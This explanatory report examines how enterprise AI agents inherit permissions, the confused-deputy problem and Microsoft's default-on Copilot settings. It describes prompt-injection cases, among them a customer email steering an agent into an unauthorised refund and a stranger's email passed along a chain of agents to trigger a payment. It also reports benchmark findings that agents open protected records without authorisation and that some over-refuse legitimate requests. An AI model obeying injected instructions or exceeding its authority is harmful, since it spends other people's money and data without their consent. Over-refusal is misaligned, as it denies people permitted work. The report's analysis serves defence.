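An order system issues a refund only if the account requesting it has permission to do so. When an agent makes the request, it may use the account of the employee chatting with it, the account of the person who built it, a shared account or its own. The same request can therefore succeed or fail depending on which account the agent uses.

Suppose a junior employee at the kettle shop may refund up to $50. A customer's $120 kettle is broken, and the employee asks an agent to refund the full price. Under the shop's rules, a refund that large needs a manager.

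Permissions are easier to compare as sets. Let U be the set of actions the user may take in the company's systems, and A the set of actions the company allows the agent's software to take. The agent also needs a tool for each action. Without a refund tool, it can't issue refunds, whatever its permissions.

### Delegated access

Under delegated access, an agent acts on behalf of the person using it, and can do only what both the user's permissions and its own allow. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives the example of Alice, who has allowed an app to read files for her. If she uses it to open a file in a colleague's private storage, the request fails because she doesn't have access to that file herself.

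If a shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to $200, the agent still can't issue a $120 refund for a junior employee whose own limit is $50. It could issue that refund for a manager with a $500 limit, because $120 is within both the manager's limit and the agent's.

Agentforce agents for employees are logged in as the person they help, so a manager and a junior employee see different data through the same agent, according to Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees*. ServiceNow calls its version of this "dynamic user" and makes it the default, according to its *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025).

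The intersection of the agent's grant and the user's access can still be large. If a chief executive runs an agent with a broad grant, the agent may get nearly all of the executive's access for a task that needs very little. Glean, which sells a workplace search and agent platform, warns about this case. ServiceNow addresses it with role masking, in which the builder lists the roles an agent may use and the agent gets only those the user also has.

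The user whose permissions apply can also change partway through a task. In Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and operations software for smaller companies, an agent can do only what both it and the user are permitted to do. But if the agent asks for help, the task continues with the permissions of whoever answers, according to Microsoft's preview documentation. If a junior employee starts a task and a manager answers a question about a delivery address, the agent might therefore have a higher refund limit for the rest of the task.

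Microsoft acknowledges that delegated access is a poor fit for work that runs when nobody is signed in. For example, an agent that starts when a complaint arrives at 3 a.m. has no signed-in user whose permissions it can use.

### A shared service account

A company can instead give the agent a standing account. The agent can then do anything that account is allowed to do, no matter who asks. If the account can issue refunds of up to $500, the junior employee can have the agent issue the $120 refund unless the refund tool separately checks who is asking.

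Agentforce agents that serve customers use such an account, which Salesforce calls an agent user. The customer has no login to the shop's Salesforce system, so the agent can't use the customer's permissions. In a guide, Salesforce (2025) sets up an agent user for an imaginary medical-device company. The agent user starts with minimal access, but is then given the role of CEO, the highest in the company's hierarchy, which opens all records that have sharing settings. Separate permissions determine what the agent may do with those records. The guide advises readers to give their own agents only the access they need.

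To make building and testing easier, the guide also replaces actions that verify the customer's identity with actions that don't, and links to instructions for restoring the checks later. A builder who followed these steps but didn't restore the checks would have an agent with very wide access and little evidence of who was talking to it.

ServiceNow's equivalent is the "AI user", an account with fixed roles for agents that need more access than the people using them. ServiceNow states that a task can then succeed "even when invoked by a user with lower privileges". A separate list controls who may start the agent but doesn't limit what it does afterwards, so for the junior employee, that list may be the only check that matters. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that before builders can save an agent, they must now choose who can use it and which identity it runs under.

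Obsidian Security's *Securing Salesforce Agentforce* (2026) says the most serious risk is an agent with broad access to sales records that answers questions from employees who couldn't open those records themselves. Obsidian, which sells protection for such systems, says all Agentforce agents run under an assigned account. Salesforce's documentation supports this for service agents but not for employee agents, so a company needs to know which kind it has.

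### The creator's credentials

In Copilot Studio, an employee who builds an agent can connect its tools with their own login. The agent then uses the creator's credentials for everyone who talks to it. Through the agent, each user can therefore do anything the creator may do with those tools, in addition to what the user's own permissions allow.

Suppose a finance manager who may refund up to $1,000 built the shop's agent and shared it with the service team. The junior employee can now get the $120 refund paid through the agent, and the order system would normally record that the manager issued it. If the manager's limit later rises to $5,000, everyone using the agent can also refund up to that amount.

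Microsoft warns that this can expose data or let people do things that only the creator's account permits. By default, builders may choose either their own credentials or the user's. An administrator can remove the first option, and each user must then sign in when a tool needs it. The change takes effect at once for existing agents too, and agents that run on a schedule or start by themselves stop working because nobody is there to sign in. That gives a company with many automated agents a practical reason to leave the option on. (Employees often share their credentials this way without realising it.)

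### The agent's own identity

An agent identity is an account that belongs to the agent itself. Microsoft's version, Entra Agent ID, is part of Entra ID, the directory that many companies use to manage sign-ins. Microsoft announced a public preview in November 2025.

According to Microsoft's *What are agent identities*, such an agent can act autonomously with permissions granted directly to its identity, or on behalf of a user with rights the user has delegated. If I is the set of permissions granted to the identity, the agent can use all of I when it acts alone. When it acts for a user, its limit is again the intersection U ∩ I.

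Suppose the shop lets its agent's identity issue refunds of up to $100. The $120 refund fails whether the agent acts alone or for the junior employee. An $80 refund, also above the employee's limit, fails if the agent acts for the employee but goes through if it acts alone. In terms of the set of actions it permits, an agent acting alone under its own identity is no safer than one with a service account.

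The advantage is that the shop can tell which agent acted and stop it. The table shows what the shop could see and do in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the agent may do | Name the order system would normally record | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated access | U ∩ A | The junior employee | Withdraw the software's permission to act for users |
| Shared service account | S | The shared account | Disable the account, along with any other agent that uses it |
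| Creator's credentials | C | The manager who built the agent | Remove the manager's login from the agent's tools |
| Agent's own identity | I, or U ∩ I when acting for a user | The agent, or the user when the agent acts for one | Disable that one identity |

Salesforce's agent users offer some of the same benefits if each agent has its own. But Salesforce's guide says these users all start with the same full name, "EinsteinServiceAgent User", and recommends renaming them.

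An Entra identity also has a named owner. When someone builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Entra records that person as the agent's sponsor. Microsoft has since added automated workflows for reassigning sponsors, so an agent can still have a sponsor after its creator leaves.

In November 2026, Microsoft extended Entra identities to agents from Salesforce, ServiceNow, Google and other outside platforms. Once a company connects one of these platforms to Agent 365, the platform's agents receive identities automatically. The company can then apply supported sign-in rules to the agents and revoke their access from the same directory it uses for staff. The feature is in preview, what it can do varies by platform, and Microsoft expects to finish the rollout in December.

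Microsoft doesn't describe the new Entra identity as replacing the permissions inside each platform. An Agentforce agent with the CEO role would presumably keep that role after it received an Entra identity, until someone changed it in Salesforce.

A company can also give too much access to an agent that has its own identity. Microsoft says new identities start with limited permissions, and that the agent, its owner or its sponsor can request more. Microsoft blocks some of the most powerful administrative roles, but Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found that agents can still receive group memberships, directory roles and direct access to applications. If the shop gives its refund agent access to payroll, the log will show when that agent opens the payroll files but won't prevent it.

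The identities can also share credentials. Compass Security explains that each identity comes from a template called a blueprint. The identity holds the permissions, but the blueprint holds the credentials used to sign in. If the shop made 40 agents from one blueprint, someone who stole the blueprint's credentials might be able to act as any of them.

The activity log for Microsoft Graph doesn't mark agents as a separate type. Microsoft says an agent identity appears there as an application, and an agent with its own user account appears as a user. An investigator has to match the entries with Entra's sign-in records to find out which came from agents.

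### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short article from the late 1980s in which Norm Hardy tells "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected folder, which also held the company's billing records. It could save debugging notes to any file the user named. When one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing information. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that folder.

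Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. The code for saving notes was correct when programmers wrote it, but it became dangerous when someone later gave the compiler access to the folder. Likewise, the shop's refund tool could work correctly until an administrator connects it to an account with a $500 limit.

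Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives its holder the right to use it. To have the compiler save notes to a file, a user would have to give it a capability for that file. A user without access to the billing file could not provide a capability for it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the idea to agents. A confused deputy arises when the user may not access something, the agent may, and the agent uses its access for the user. In the shop's case, the $120 refund is outside U but inside S or C. Delegated access prevents this particular mistake because U ∩ A contains nothing outside U. (It still depends on the platform knowing who the user is, and ServiceNow had to fix a flaw that let outsiders impersonate employees.)

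Prompt injection can let someone else use the authority of the person an agent is working for. Suppose a manager with a $500 refund limit asks an agent to deal with a complaint, and the customer's email contains an instruction to refund $150 for a kettle that cost $120. If the agent follows it, the refund passes every permission check because both the manager and the agent are allowed to issue that amount.

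In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models are especially prone to this because they read instructions and data in one stream, whereas a database can keep commands separate from data. He calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends limiting the damage, since the weakness may never be completely fixed.

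David C favours reducing the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, an approach from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that reads a customer's complaint is then limited to U ∩ A ∩ X, where X is what the customer may do. Customers can't issue refunds to themselves, so the agent couldn't issue them either. This stops the dishonest customer, but it also stops the agent from paying honest ones, so a person or a separate process that never reads the complaint has to issue the refund.

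The model could also check whether a request is allowed. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 100 workplace tasks, such as paying an invoice to a new recipient. Each task had two versions, usually with the same request, but the company's records authorised it in only one. To pass, an agent had to complete the authorised version and cause no violation in the other. The best configuration scored 59.8%. Zhao and Lin used earlier model runs to make the tasks harder, so scores would probably be higher on everyday requests.

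In the unauthorised versions, 78.3% of violations came from agents opening protected records before checking whether they were allowed to. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions made after an agent had gathered enough evidence. Some models were too cautious instead, and two GPT-6.2 configurations refused 31.8% to 45.2% of legitimate requests.

On 12 tasks from a separate set, agents using four different models had success rates between 30.6% and 86.1%. Telling the agents which checks to make raised all four rates to at least 97.2%. The shop could likewise tell its agent to check the employee's refund limit before doing anything else. But the tests included no prompt injection, so they don't show whether an agent would still follow such an instruction after reading a hostile email. Zhao and Lin treat the model's judgement as an extra layer on top of enforced permissions.

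### When agents call each other

Suppose the junior employee's request goes to a support agent that may refund up to $50. The support agent can't refund $120, so it passes the request to a finance agent that may refund up to $500. If the finance agent issues the refund, the employee has exceeded both their own limit and the support agent's.

If each agent in a chain does what the previous one asks, the chain can use nearly all of its agents' combined permissions. It may fall short because some agents refuse requests or have few tools. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so the finance agent would treat the support agent's message like any other prompt.

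*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an outsider could exploit such a chain. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, which requires only read access. One of the messages it reads is a stranger's email requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent pays with its own valid credentials. The payment service can confirm which agent called it, but not that the request came from the stranger's email.

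It is safer for authority to shrink at each handover. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), each agent can do only what both the previous agent's authority and its own role allow, and the surrounding software, not the agent, calculates this. The finance agent would then be limited to $50 for this request, even if its usual limit is higher.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that authority can't grow along a chain of agents if every handover only narrows it and a checkpoint verifies each one. The second agent's permissions are a subset of the first's, the third's are a subset of the second's, and so on, so the last agent's permissions must lie within the original grant. The checks can be fast; one system the paper cites took about 0.22 milliseconds per handover.

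But narrowing can prevent an agent from doing the job it was called to do. Companies often use a second agent because it can do something the first can't, such as read bank details. Under strict narrowing, the finance agent loses that access whenever the support agent calls it. The shop must then either give the support agent more access or send the request to a person with the right authority.

ServiceNow supports both approaches. Its *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) describes a chain from a workflow to an agent to a tool. With dynamic users and role masking, each step can use only the roles that remain from the previous step. But a step that runs as an AI user gets all of that account's roles, with no masking. The next step then checks its access list against the AI user, so the junior employee's $50 limit no longer applies from that point on.

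Narrowing permissions also doesn't limit totals. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a company in which five service roles, including support, billing and retention, could each compensate the same customer. Each payment could be within the paying agent's limit while the total exceeded the company's cap. For example, if the shop's cap is $100 per customer and five agents each pay a permitted $40, the customer receives $200. Preventing that requires a running total that all five agents share. *Bounded Agents* proposes a similar budget for the whole chain, which the agents can't change, with ceilings on measures such as the number of irreversible actions.

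## What was switched on unless a customer objected?

Permissions limit what an agent can do once a company has decided to use it. With many Copilot features, Microsoft made that decision for its customers and gave administrators some time to reverse it. These features are default-on, meaning they are active unless an administrator or user turns them off.

Microsoft announces these changes in its Message Center, a feed of notices to administrators, and several outside sites keep copies. Readers can use the copies to follow Microsoft's defaults date by date, but the copies don't show whether Microsoft relies on defaults more than its rivals do.

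A default can install software on employees' computers, let an assistant read more data, send data to another company or let an agent take actions. Some defaults do several of these. If a company later changes its mind, an administrator can uninstall an app or narrow what Copilot reads, but can't take back an email that another company's computers have already processed or a refund that an agent has paid.

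### Fifteen days to say no to OpenAI

Copilot already used OpenAI's models in 2025, but Microsoft ran them on its own computers through its Azure cloud service. On 9 July 2026, Microsoft told administrators that OpenAI would also become a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Copilot could then send an employee's question, and the passages retrieved to answer it, to computers OpenAI operates. In the kettle case, OpenAI might process the customer's complaint and the shop's earlier replies.

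According to Microsoft Message Center's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), a new setting began to appear on 9 July, switched off. On Friday 24 July, Microsoft would switch it on for eligible customers whose administrators had done nothing. Administrators had ten full working days between the two dates. If the kettle shop's only administrator left for a two-week holiday on the evening of 10 July, she would have had one working day to deal with the notice, and the setting would be on when she came back.

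She also had to understand that "off" was temporary. OpenAI was disabled on 10 July, but Microsoft would change the setting unless an administrator had updated it, according to Topedia's *OpenAI as a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio* (2026), a guide by the systems engineer Tobias Asböck. To keep OpenAI disabled, she had to open the Copilot settings in the admin center, expand the full list, find "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors" and select "No users". She could also have allowed OpenAI for chosen employees only.

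Microsoft said in one part of the notice that the setting would start disabled and that administrators "can choose to enable" it. Elsewhere it wrote "Admin action required" and warned that it would enable the setting automatically. A reader who saw only the first passage could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to do.

The administrator then needed to know what her company had promised its own customers. Microsoft's usual contract terms and data protection agreement cover the OpenAI-run models, with some exceptions. According to Topedia, one exception is that Microsoft's commitments to process data within a particular country don't apply to these models. A company that had promised its clients in-country processing could break that promise by missing one notice. The EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe, covers the models, also with exceptions.

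Microsoft made the change so that customers would get new OpenAI models sooner. That reason was weaker for GPT-5.6, the first model in the arrangement, because Microsoft also planned to offer it through Azure. But Microsoft warned that the Azure version might not be available in every part of Copilot, and that choosing "No users" might disable some features.

In *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* (2026), the analyst David Berry treats the change as a new risk for customers to assess, since requests can now leave the infrastructure that Microsoft operates. Microsoft says subprocessors may use the data only to provide the services it engaged them for. A customer still has to rely on a second company's staff and security, and Microsoft advises customers to verify which AI subprocessors are turned on.

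### When "off" didn't count as an answer

Other products also distinguished between a setting that was off and one that somebody had turned off. In September 2025, Microsoft was about to enable a standalone version of Copilot in Power BI, its tool for business reports. In *Standalone Copilot*, a customer posting as sba_ur quoted Microsoft's instructions for opting out, which were to turn the setting on and then off again before the deadline. Because the customer's reports were in Canada and its Copilot service was in the United States, it asked whether leaving the feature on would break the rules on where its data could go.

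Copilot in SharePoint followed in mid-June 2026. Until then, administrators had to opt in to this preview, but Microsoft planned to show it automatically to everyone with a full Copilot licence. For customers who had never changed the setting that controls it, Microsoft would switch the value from "NoSites" to "AllSites". It said it would respect existing opt-outs.

In Topedia's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites*, Asböck advises administrators who want to opt out to set "NoSites" again, even if it is already the value, so that the system records a deliberate choice. He "would also not trust the Microsoft rollout" and suggests a reminder to check the setting afterwards. His caution is understandable, because an administrator who sees "NoSites" has no obvious way to tell whether someone chose it or it is the old default.

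From 15 December 2025, two of Microsoft's agents stayed available to everyone with a Copilot licence, even if an administrator had turned agents off. These were Researcher, which writes reports from a company's files and the web, and Analyst, which works with data. Employees whose agents were off no longer saw the two in the side menu but could still open them through the tools menu. Administrators could block them only individually, in a separate inventory of agents.

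According to Microsoft Message Center's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), the change reflected customer feedback and kept basic tools available. That is plausible, since a company might turn agents off because of what its own staff could build and still want Microsoft's research tool. But a company that had turned agents off because it wanted none now had to turn off Researcher and Analyst separately.

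### Exceptions for Europe

Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Copilot in September 2025, but administrators had to opt in. Anthropic's contract terms covered their use, rather than Microsoft's commitments on data location and auditing. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) says of the launch that it "seemed like the capability was rushed out".

On 8 December 2025, Microsoft announced that Anthropic would become a subprocessor under Microsoft's terms and that Anthropic's models would be on by default for most commercial customers from 7 January 2026. Administrators had 30 days' notice, though this included the Christmas holidays. The new setting was clearer than the later one for OpenAI because it already showed "on" for customers the default would affect, and they could turn it off immediately. The models reached some customers later than planned.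 itelio's *Coming Soon* (2026), a copy of the updated notice, attributes the delay in Researcher to additional validation.

The same Office 365 for IT Pros article welcomes the new terms. Its author planned to enable the models because Claude produced better results in Researcher. Many administrators may have agreed, so a setting left on isn't evidence that a company failed to notice it.

In the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), Anthropic's models stayed off unless an administrator turned them on. Microsoft hadn't brought the models into its EU Data Boundary, so using them meant processing data outside the area where Microsoft had promised to keep it. Microsoft didn't offer the models in its government clouds.

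The European exception applied in full for less than four months. Microsoft then created a second setting for Anthropic models in its Office programs, which applied even where the main Anthropic setting was off. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, a copy of the notice, gives 4 May 2026 as the start date for Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow in the summer. The models would process data outside the EU Data Boundary, though Microsoft said it would store no customer data there. In the notice, Microsoft did not distinguish between companies that had rejected Anthropic and those that had never looked at the setting.

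European tenants may not all have had the same default. Microsoft says the Office setting is on for European tenants created after 25 March 2026 and tells older tenants to check their own notices.

Microsoft used the same cut-off date for flex routing, which lets it process Copilot requests in the United States, Canada or Australia when its European computers are too busy. No new company receives the data, but the employee's question leaves the region, along with the emails and files Copilot has added to it. Microsoft says it encrypts the data in transit and at rest, and stores only limited data outside the boundary, with direct identifiers replaced.

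Microsoft planned to turn flex routing on for existing European tenants on 17 April 2026. Ten days earlier, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare* (2026) complained of the short notice. It argued that European customers could no longer assume Microsoft's defaults were cautious, and that companies that used to trust them would now have to check every change for its legal effects. The article also questioned whether Copilot was busy enough to need flex routing.

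Microsoft partly gave way on flex routing. ITdaily's *Microsoft keeps Copilot data within the EU by default* reports that Microsoft changed the opt-out to an opt-in. But schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* (2026) describes a narrower concession, in which the feature might be off by default for large companies, schools and public bodies, depending on how Microsoft had classified them. Readers of Office 365 for IT Pros found that one Microsoft notice listed flex routing as on for their tenant and another listed it as off. Microsoft's own page still lists it as on for eligible tenants created after 25 March. A small German firm and a large one might therefore have opposite defaults, and neither could tell from the news coverage which one applied to it.

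The exceptions also cover different parts of Europe. In June 2026, Microsoft resumed automatic installation of the Copilot app on Windows computers with its Office programs. Microsoft Message Center's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Apps installation on devices with Microsoft 365 Apps* (2025) excludes customers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The exception for the app therefore did not cover British or Swiss companies, although the original exception for Anthropic had.

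Microsoft said installing the app would make Copilot easier for employees to find. Of all these defaults, this one probably has the smallest direct effect on a company's data, because installing the app doesn't change which files an employee can open. But it may increase Copilot use, which would make it more likely that someone comes across an overshared file.

### Connectors to other companies

In late April 2026, Microsoft began giving Copilot users ready-made connectors to outside services, including Google Calendar, Notion (for notes and documents), HubSpot and the financial data company Moody's. Microsoft turned them on by default for companies with full Copilot licences. The connectors fetch information when an employee asks for it and don't copy it into Microsoft's index.

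The default lets employees connect Copilot to outside accounts without the company first deciding whether they may. Each employee still has to make the connection, so the default doesn't automatically give Copilot access to every employee's calendar. An employee who keeps customer notes in Notion could link them to Copilot without asking anyone, and Copilot's requests to Notion might contain details from the company's own files.

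Microsoft switched the connectors on by default, and the customer was responsible for what they sent. Administrators had seven days to review the connectors before employees could use them, according to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), another copy of a Microsoft notice. Microsoft advised them to use the week to check each service against the company's security rules and contracts. It also stated that a customer who uses connectors authorises Microsoft to send personal data to the outside services.

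Administrators could turn off federated Copilot connectors one at a time in the admin center. Topedia's *How to disable all Federated Copilot Connectors by default* (2026) shows that turning them all off at once required a command-line tool, which many administrators of small companies may never have used.

An earlier version drew a sharper complaint in Topedia's *Researcher Agent now includes seven pre-enabled 3rd-party connectors*. Asböck objected that Microsoft had enabled connectors for users in its early-access programme, but that companies on the normal update schedule couldn't see the settings for managing them. An administrator at one of those companies who read the notice on the first day would still have had no setting to turn the connectors off.

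### Did defaults also let agents act?

Copilot in SharePoint can change content, unlike most of the defaults so far, which install software, widen what Copilot can read or send data somewhere new. Employees with editing rights can ask it to reorganise a document library, build a site or update a page. It works within the employee's permissions and starts only when asked, but a badly worded request could rearrange a whole library, whereas an employee working by hand might stop after moving a few files.

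Microsoft was more cautious with Cowork. When it became generally available on 16 June 2026, an administrator had to turn on usage-based billing before anyone could use it. Early-access users would lose Cowork after June if their company hadn't done so. itelio's *Copilot Cowork generally available today* (2026), a copy of the notice, adds that Cowork's ability to operate a web browser, then in early access, was off until an administrator enabled it.

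Billing thus controlled access to agents that can act, although an administrator who turned it on may have been thinking mainly about cost. In September, Microsoft announced that it would turn billing on by default for new purchases of Copilot Business, the version for small and medium-sized companies. The change would apply from 19 October for direct purchases and from 2 November for those made through partners that resell and manage Microsoft's products. Buyers would get Cowork without the separate step required in June.

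Microsoft said this would spare customers a complicated set-up because it would create the necessary Azure account and spending policy for them. According to DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026), the policy also covers "future eligible services", so a company that accepted it in order to use Cowork might get access to a later agent without making another decision. Customers who already had a spending policy would keep it. Any customer could switch off the billing, which would also switch off everything that depends on it.

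Microsoft moved the start date for partner sales twice. It first postponed the date to 1 December and announced a default limit of 4,000 credits, worth about $40, per user per month (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*). The licences cost $18 to $32, so reaching the limit would more than double a user's monthly cost. A business with 25 users could owe $1,000 a month in usage charges. Partners could lower the limit to zero, which stops both the charges and the access.

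On 4 November, Microsoft postponed the change again, to some time between January and March 2027. Microsoft told partners, "We heard your feedback", according to *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* (Millward, 2026). Both delays concern sales through partners.

The partners Millward quotes talked about budgets and billing, and none mentioned what Cowork might do in a customer's systems. Some saw an opportunity, including Chris Regan, whose firm sells Microsoft products in New Jersey. He said the initial shock over usage-based prices had subsided and more customers were asking for Cowork.

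The table lists the main changes by the date Microsoft set for each.

| Change | Date | What it opened up | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and Analyst stay available when agents are off | 15 December 2025 | Data readable | Tenants that block each agent separately |
| Anthropic models in Copilot | 7 January 2026 | Data sent to a new company | EU, EFTA and UK; government clouds |
| Flex routing | 17 April 2026 | Data sent to another region | Some larger organisations, schools and public bodies |
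| Connectors to outside services | Late April 2026 | Outside data readable; data sent to other companies | Connectors an administrator disables |
| Anthropic models in Excel and PowerPoint for European tenants | 4 May 2026 | Data sent to a new company | Some tenants created before 25 March 2026 may differ |
| Copilot app | Mid-June 2026 | Software installed | European Economic Area |
| Copilot in SharePoint | Mid-June 2026 | Data readable; actions allowed | Tenants that had opted out |
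| OpenAI-run models | 24 July 2026 | Data sent to a new company | Government clouds |
| Usage-based billing for new Copilot Business purchases | 19 October 2026 (direct); January to March 2027 (partners) | Actions allowed, through Cowork | Customers with an existing spending policy |

Only two of the nine changes gave employees new ways to have Copilot act. Neither made an agent start work on its own, and Cowork submits recommended actions for approval. Other makers' defaults on actions vary. HubSpot's agents need approval, while ServiceNow's could find one another and pass on work. This evidence suggests that makers have been quicker to open up data by default than to let agents act. Microsoft's billing plan would narrow that gap for small companies, which are also the least likely to employ someone who reads every notice.

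### Copilot and the price of home subscriptions

Microsoft also added Copilot to its Personal and Family subscriptions, which have no administrator. In Australia, it did this on 31 October 2024 and raised yearly prices at the next renewal, from A$109 to A$159 for a Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for a Family plan.

Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, took Microsoft to court a year later for allegedly misleading about 2.7 million customers by telling them to accept the new price or cancel. Customers could also keep the old price by switching to a "Classic" plan without Copilot, but they saw this option only after they had started to cancel. The ACCC alleges in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that the company deliberately hid the plan to keep more people on the expensive one. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*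 reports that Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

Regulators elsewhere reacted differently to the same practice. Gelling (2025) reports in *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator* that New Zealand's Commerce Commission decided not to investigate a consumer group's complaint. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation on 29 July 2026. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* that in Britain a Personal plan with Copilot costs £84.99 a year and the Classic plan costs £59.99.

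The Australian case concerns prices and excludes business subscriptions, so it can't settle whether Microsoft's notices to companies were adequate. Those notices explained how to opt out, but the two emails and the blog post at the centre of the ACCC's case didn't mention the Classic plan.

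## Who approved the wider access?

Even an administrator who reads every Microsoft notice controls only part of what an agent can do. For example, an employee of the kettle shop might build a refund agent in Copilot Studio. The agent starts when a complaint arrives, looks up the order and proposes a refund, which a colleague approves. Several people's decisions led to that refund, and each person saw a different part of the agent.

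| Who | What they decide | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's product team | Which tools, triggers and defaults the platform offers | How the software works and how it did in the maker's tests | The shop's refund rules and overshared files |
| The buyer | Which products to pay for, and for how long | The price, the contract and the security certificates | Features the maker will add later |
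| The administrator | Which connectors are available and who may build agents | Settings, notices and the list of agents | Whether a particular agent's refund rule makes sense |
| The employee who builds the agent | Its trigger, instructions, tools and login | The task and a few test cases | How the agent will handle unusual complaints |
| The colleague who approves | Whether one refund goes ahead | The amount and perhaps the complaint | Everything else the agent read or did |

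The buyer's decision lasts longest. Microsoft's agreements with large customers typically run for three years, according to *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), an assessment of Copilot by the Danish government agencies Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It. Microsoft's data protection terms stay fixed for that period, but new features can come with new terms. If those terms are materially worse, the customer can decline the feature and keep what it already had. A company that signed a three-year agreement in December 2023 agreed to a Copilot that drafted and summarised, and that agreement would still have been running when Cowork arrived and Autopilot entered early access.

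The administrator sees more than the others, but mostly one change at a time. Microsoft (2025) announced "readiness packages" of recommended Copilot settings that the administrator can review and apply together. The notice's only legal guidance is "No compliance considerations identified, review as appropriate for your organization." Microsoft can't know what the shop has promised its customers, so an administrator who may have no legal training has to judge compliance.

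None of the five sees everything the agent could do by combining its data, tools and login, alongside the shop's other agents. Someone could work out much of this from the contract, the settings and the builder's instructions, but that isn't part of any of the five's jobs. The maker's knowledge of how the agent behaves is harder to get.

### What makers tell their customers

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each product in the Index, such as test results, outside audits and known incidents. They found no public information for 69 of the 104 entries (66%) covering the 13 enterprise platforms, compared with 60% of entries for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

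A company with an empty entry may have run the test and kept the results private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The Index describes the market at the end of 2025, before Cowork and Autopilot.

Only four products had their own system card, a developer's report on how it tested an AI system and what it found. They were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and none is an enterprise workflow platform. A platform's buyer can often read a system card for the underlying model, but that card doesn't cover the platform's tools and triggers or the instructions the shop's employee wrote.

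Makers of enterprise agents mostly publish evidence of data security and legal compliance. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into Breeze but published neither the method nor the results. The AI Agent Index's entry for ServiceNow AI Agents lists a programme for reporting security flaws but no safety evaluations or outside tests.

Staufer and colleagues call a deployed agent a "joint product" of the platform and the customer. The maker can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect how the model works. The researchers say this shared role can lead to stronger protections, presumably because neither side can rely on the other. But they warn of "accountability diffusion", in which no single organisation is clearly responsible.

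Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and it must justify that use. The shop is the controller for its customers' complaints, while Microsoft mostly acts as a processor, handling data on the shop's instructions. The shop therefore carries the main legal responsibility for a product that Microsoft knows much more about.

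### Dutch universities and the government hold back

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when a use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. In a DPIA, the controller sets out what could go wrong for those people and how it will prevent that harm.

SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, published a data protection impact assessment of Copilot in December 2024. SURF found four high risks and advised institutions not to use Copilot for the time being. This advice could affect who got access, because staff and students needed their institution's permission to use Copilot, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant* (2025).

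One risk was that wrong personal details in a generated text could harm someone's finances or reputation. Another was that Microsoft kept some usage data for an unknown period, which could allow someone to identify the people it described. PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* reports that the central government's supplier-management team, SLM, and the municipalities' security service also advised against Copilot until Microsoft had dealt with the four risks. In a memo of 18 December 2024, published as Gemeente.nu's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), the government wrote that Microsoft had made no concrete commitments, so there were no effective measures yet.

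Nine months later, SURF lowered its ratings to two medium risks and nine low ones, according to *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) by Privacy Company, the consultancy that did the assessment. The consultancy was still concerned about inaccurate or incomplete personal data in answers and about Microsoft keeping usage records for 18 months. SURF now allowed limited use but advised restraint.

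The low ratings also depended on each institution taking the recommended measures, such as blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine, writing a clear AI policy and monitoring the quality of the work. Even after SURF's assessment, each university still had to decide which tasks were suitable for Copilot.

In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser, who leads Microsoft's public-sector work in the Netherlands, reports that a reassessment in May 2026 left the advice and the two medium risks unchanged. Kimmijser responds that users should check Copilot's answers and that data needed to keep the service secure and working is kept for at most 18 months.

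### Denmark looks for someone to own the risk

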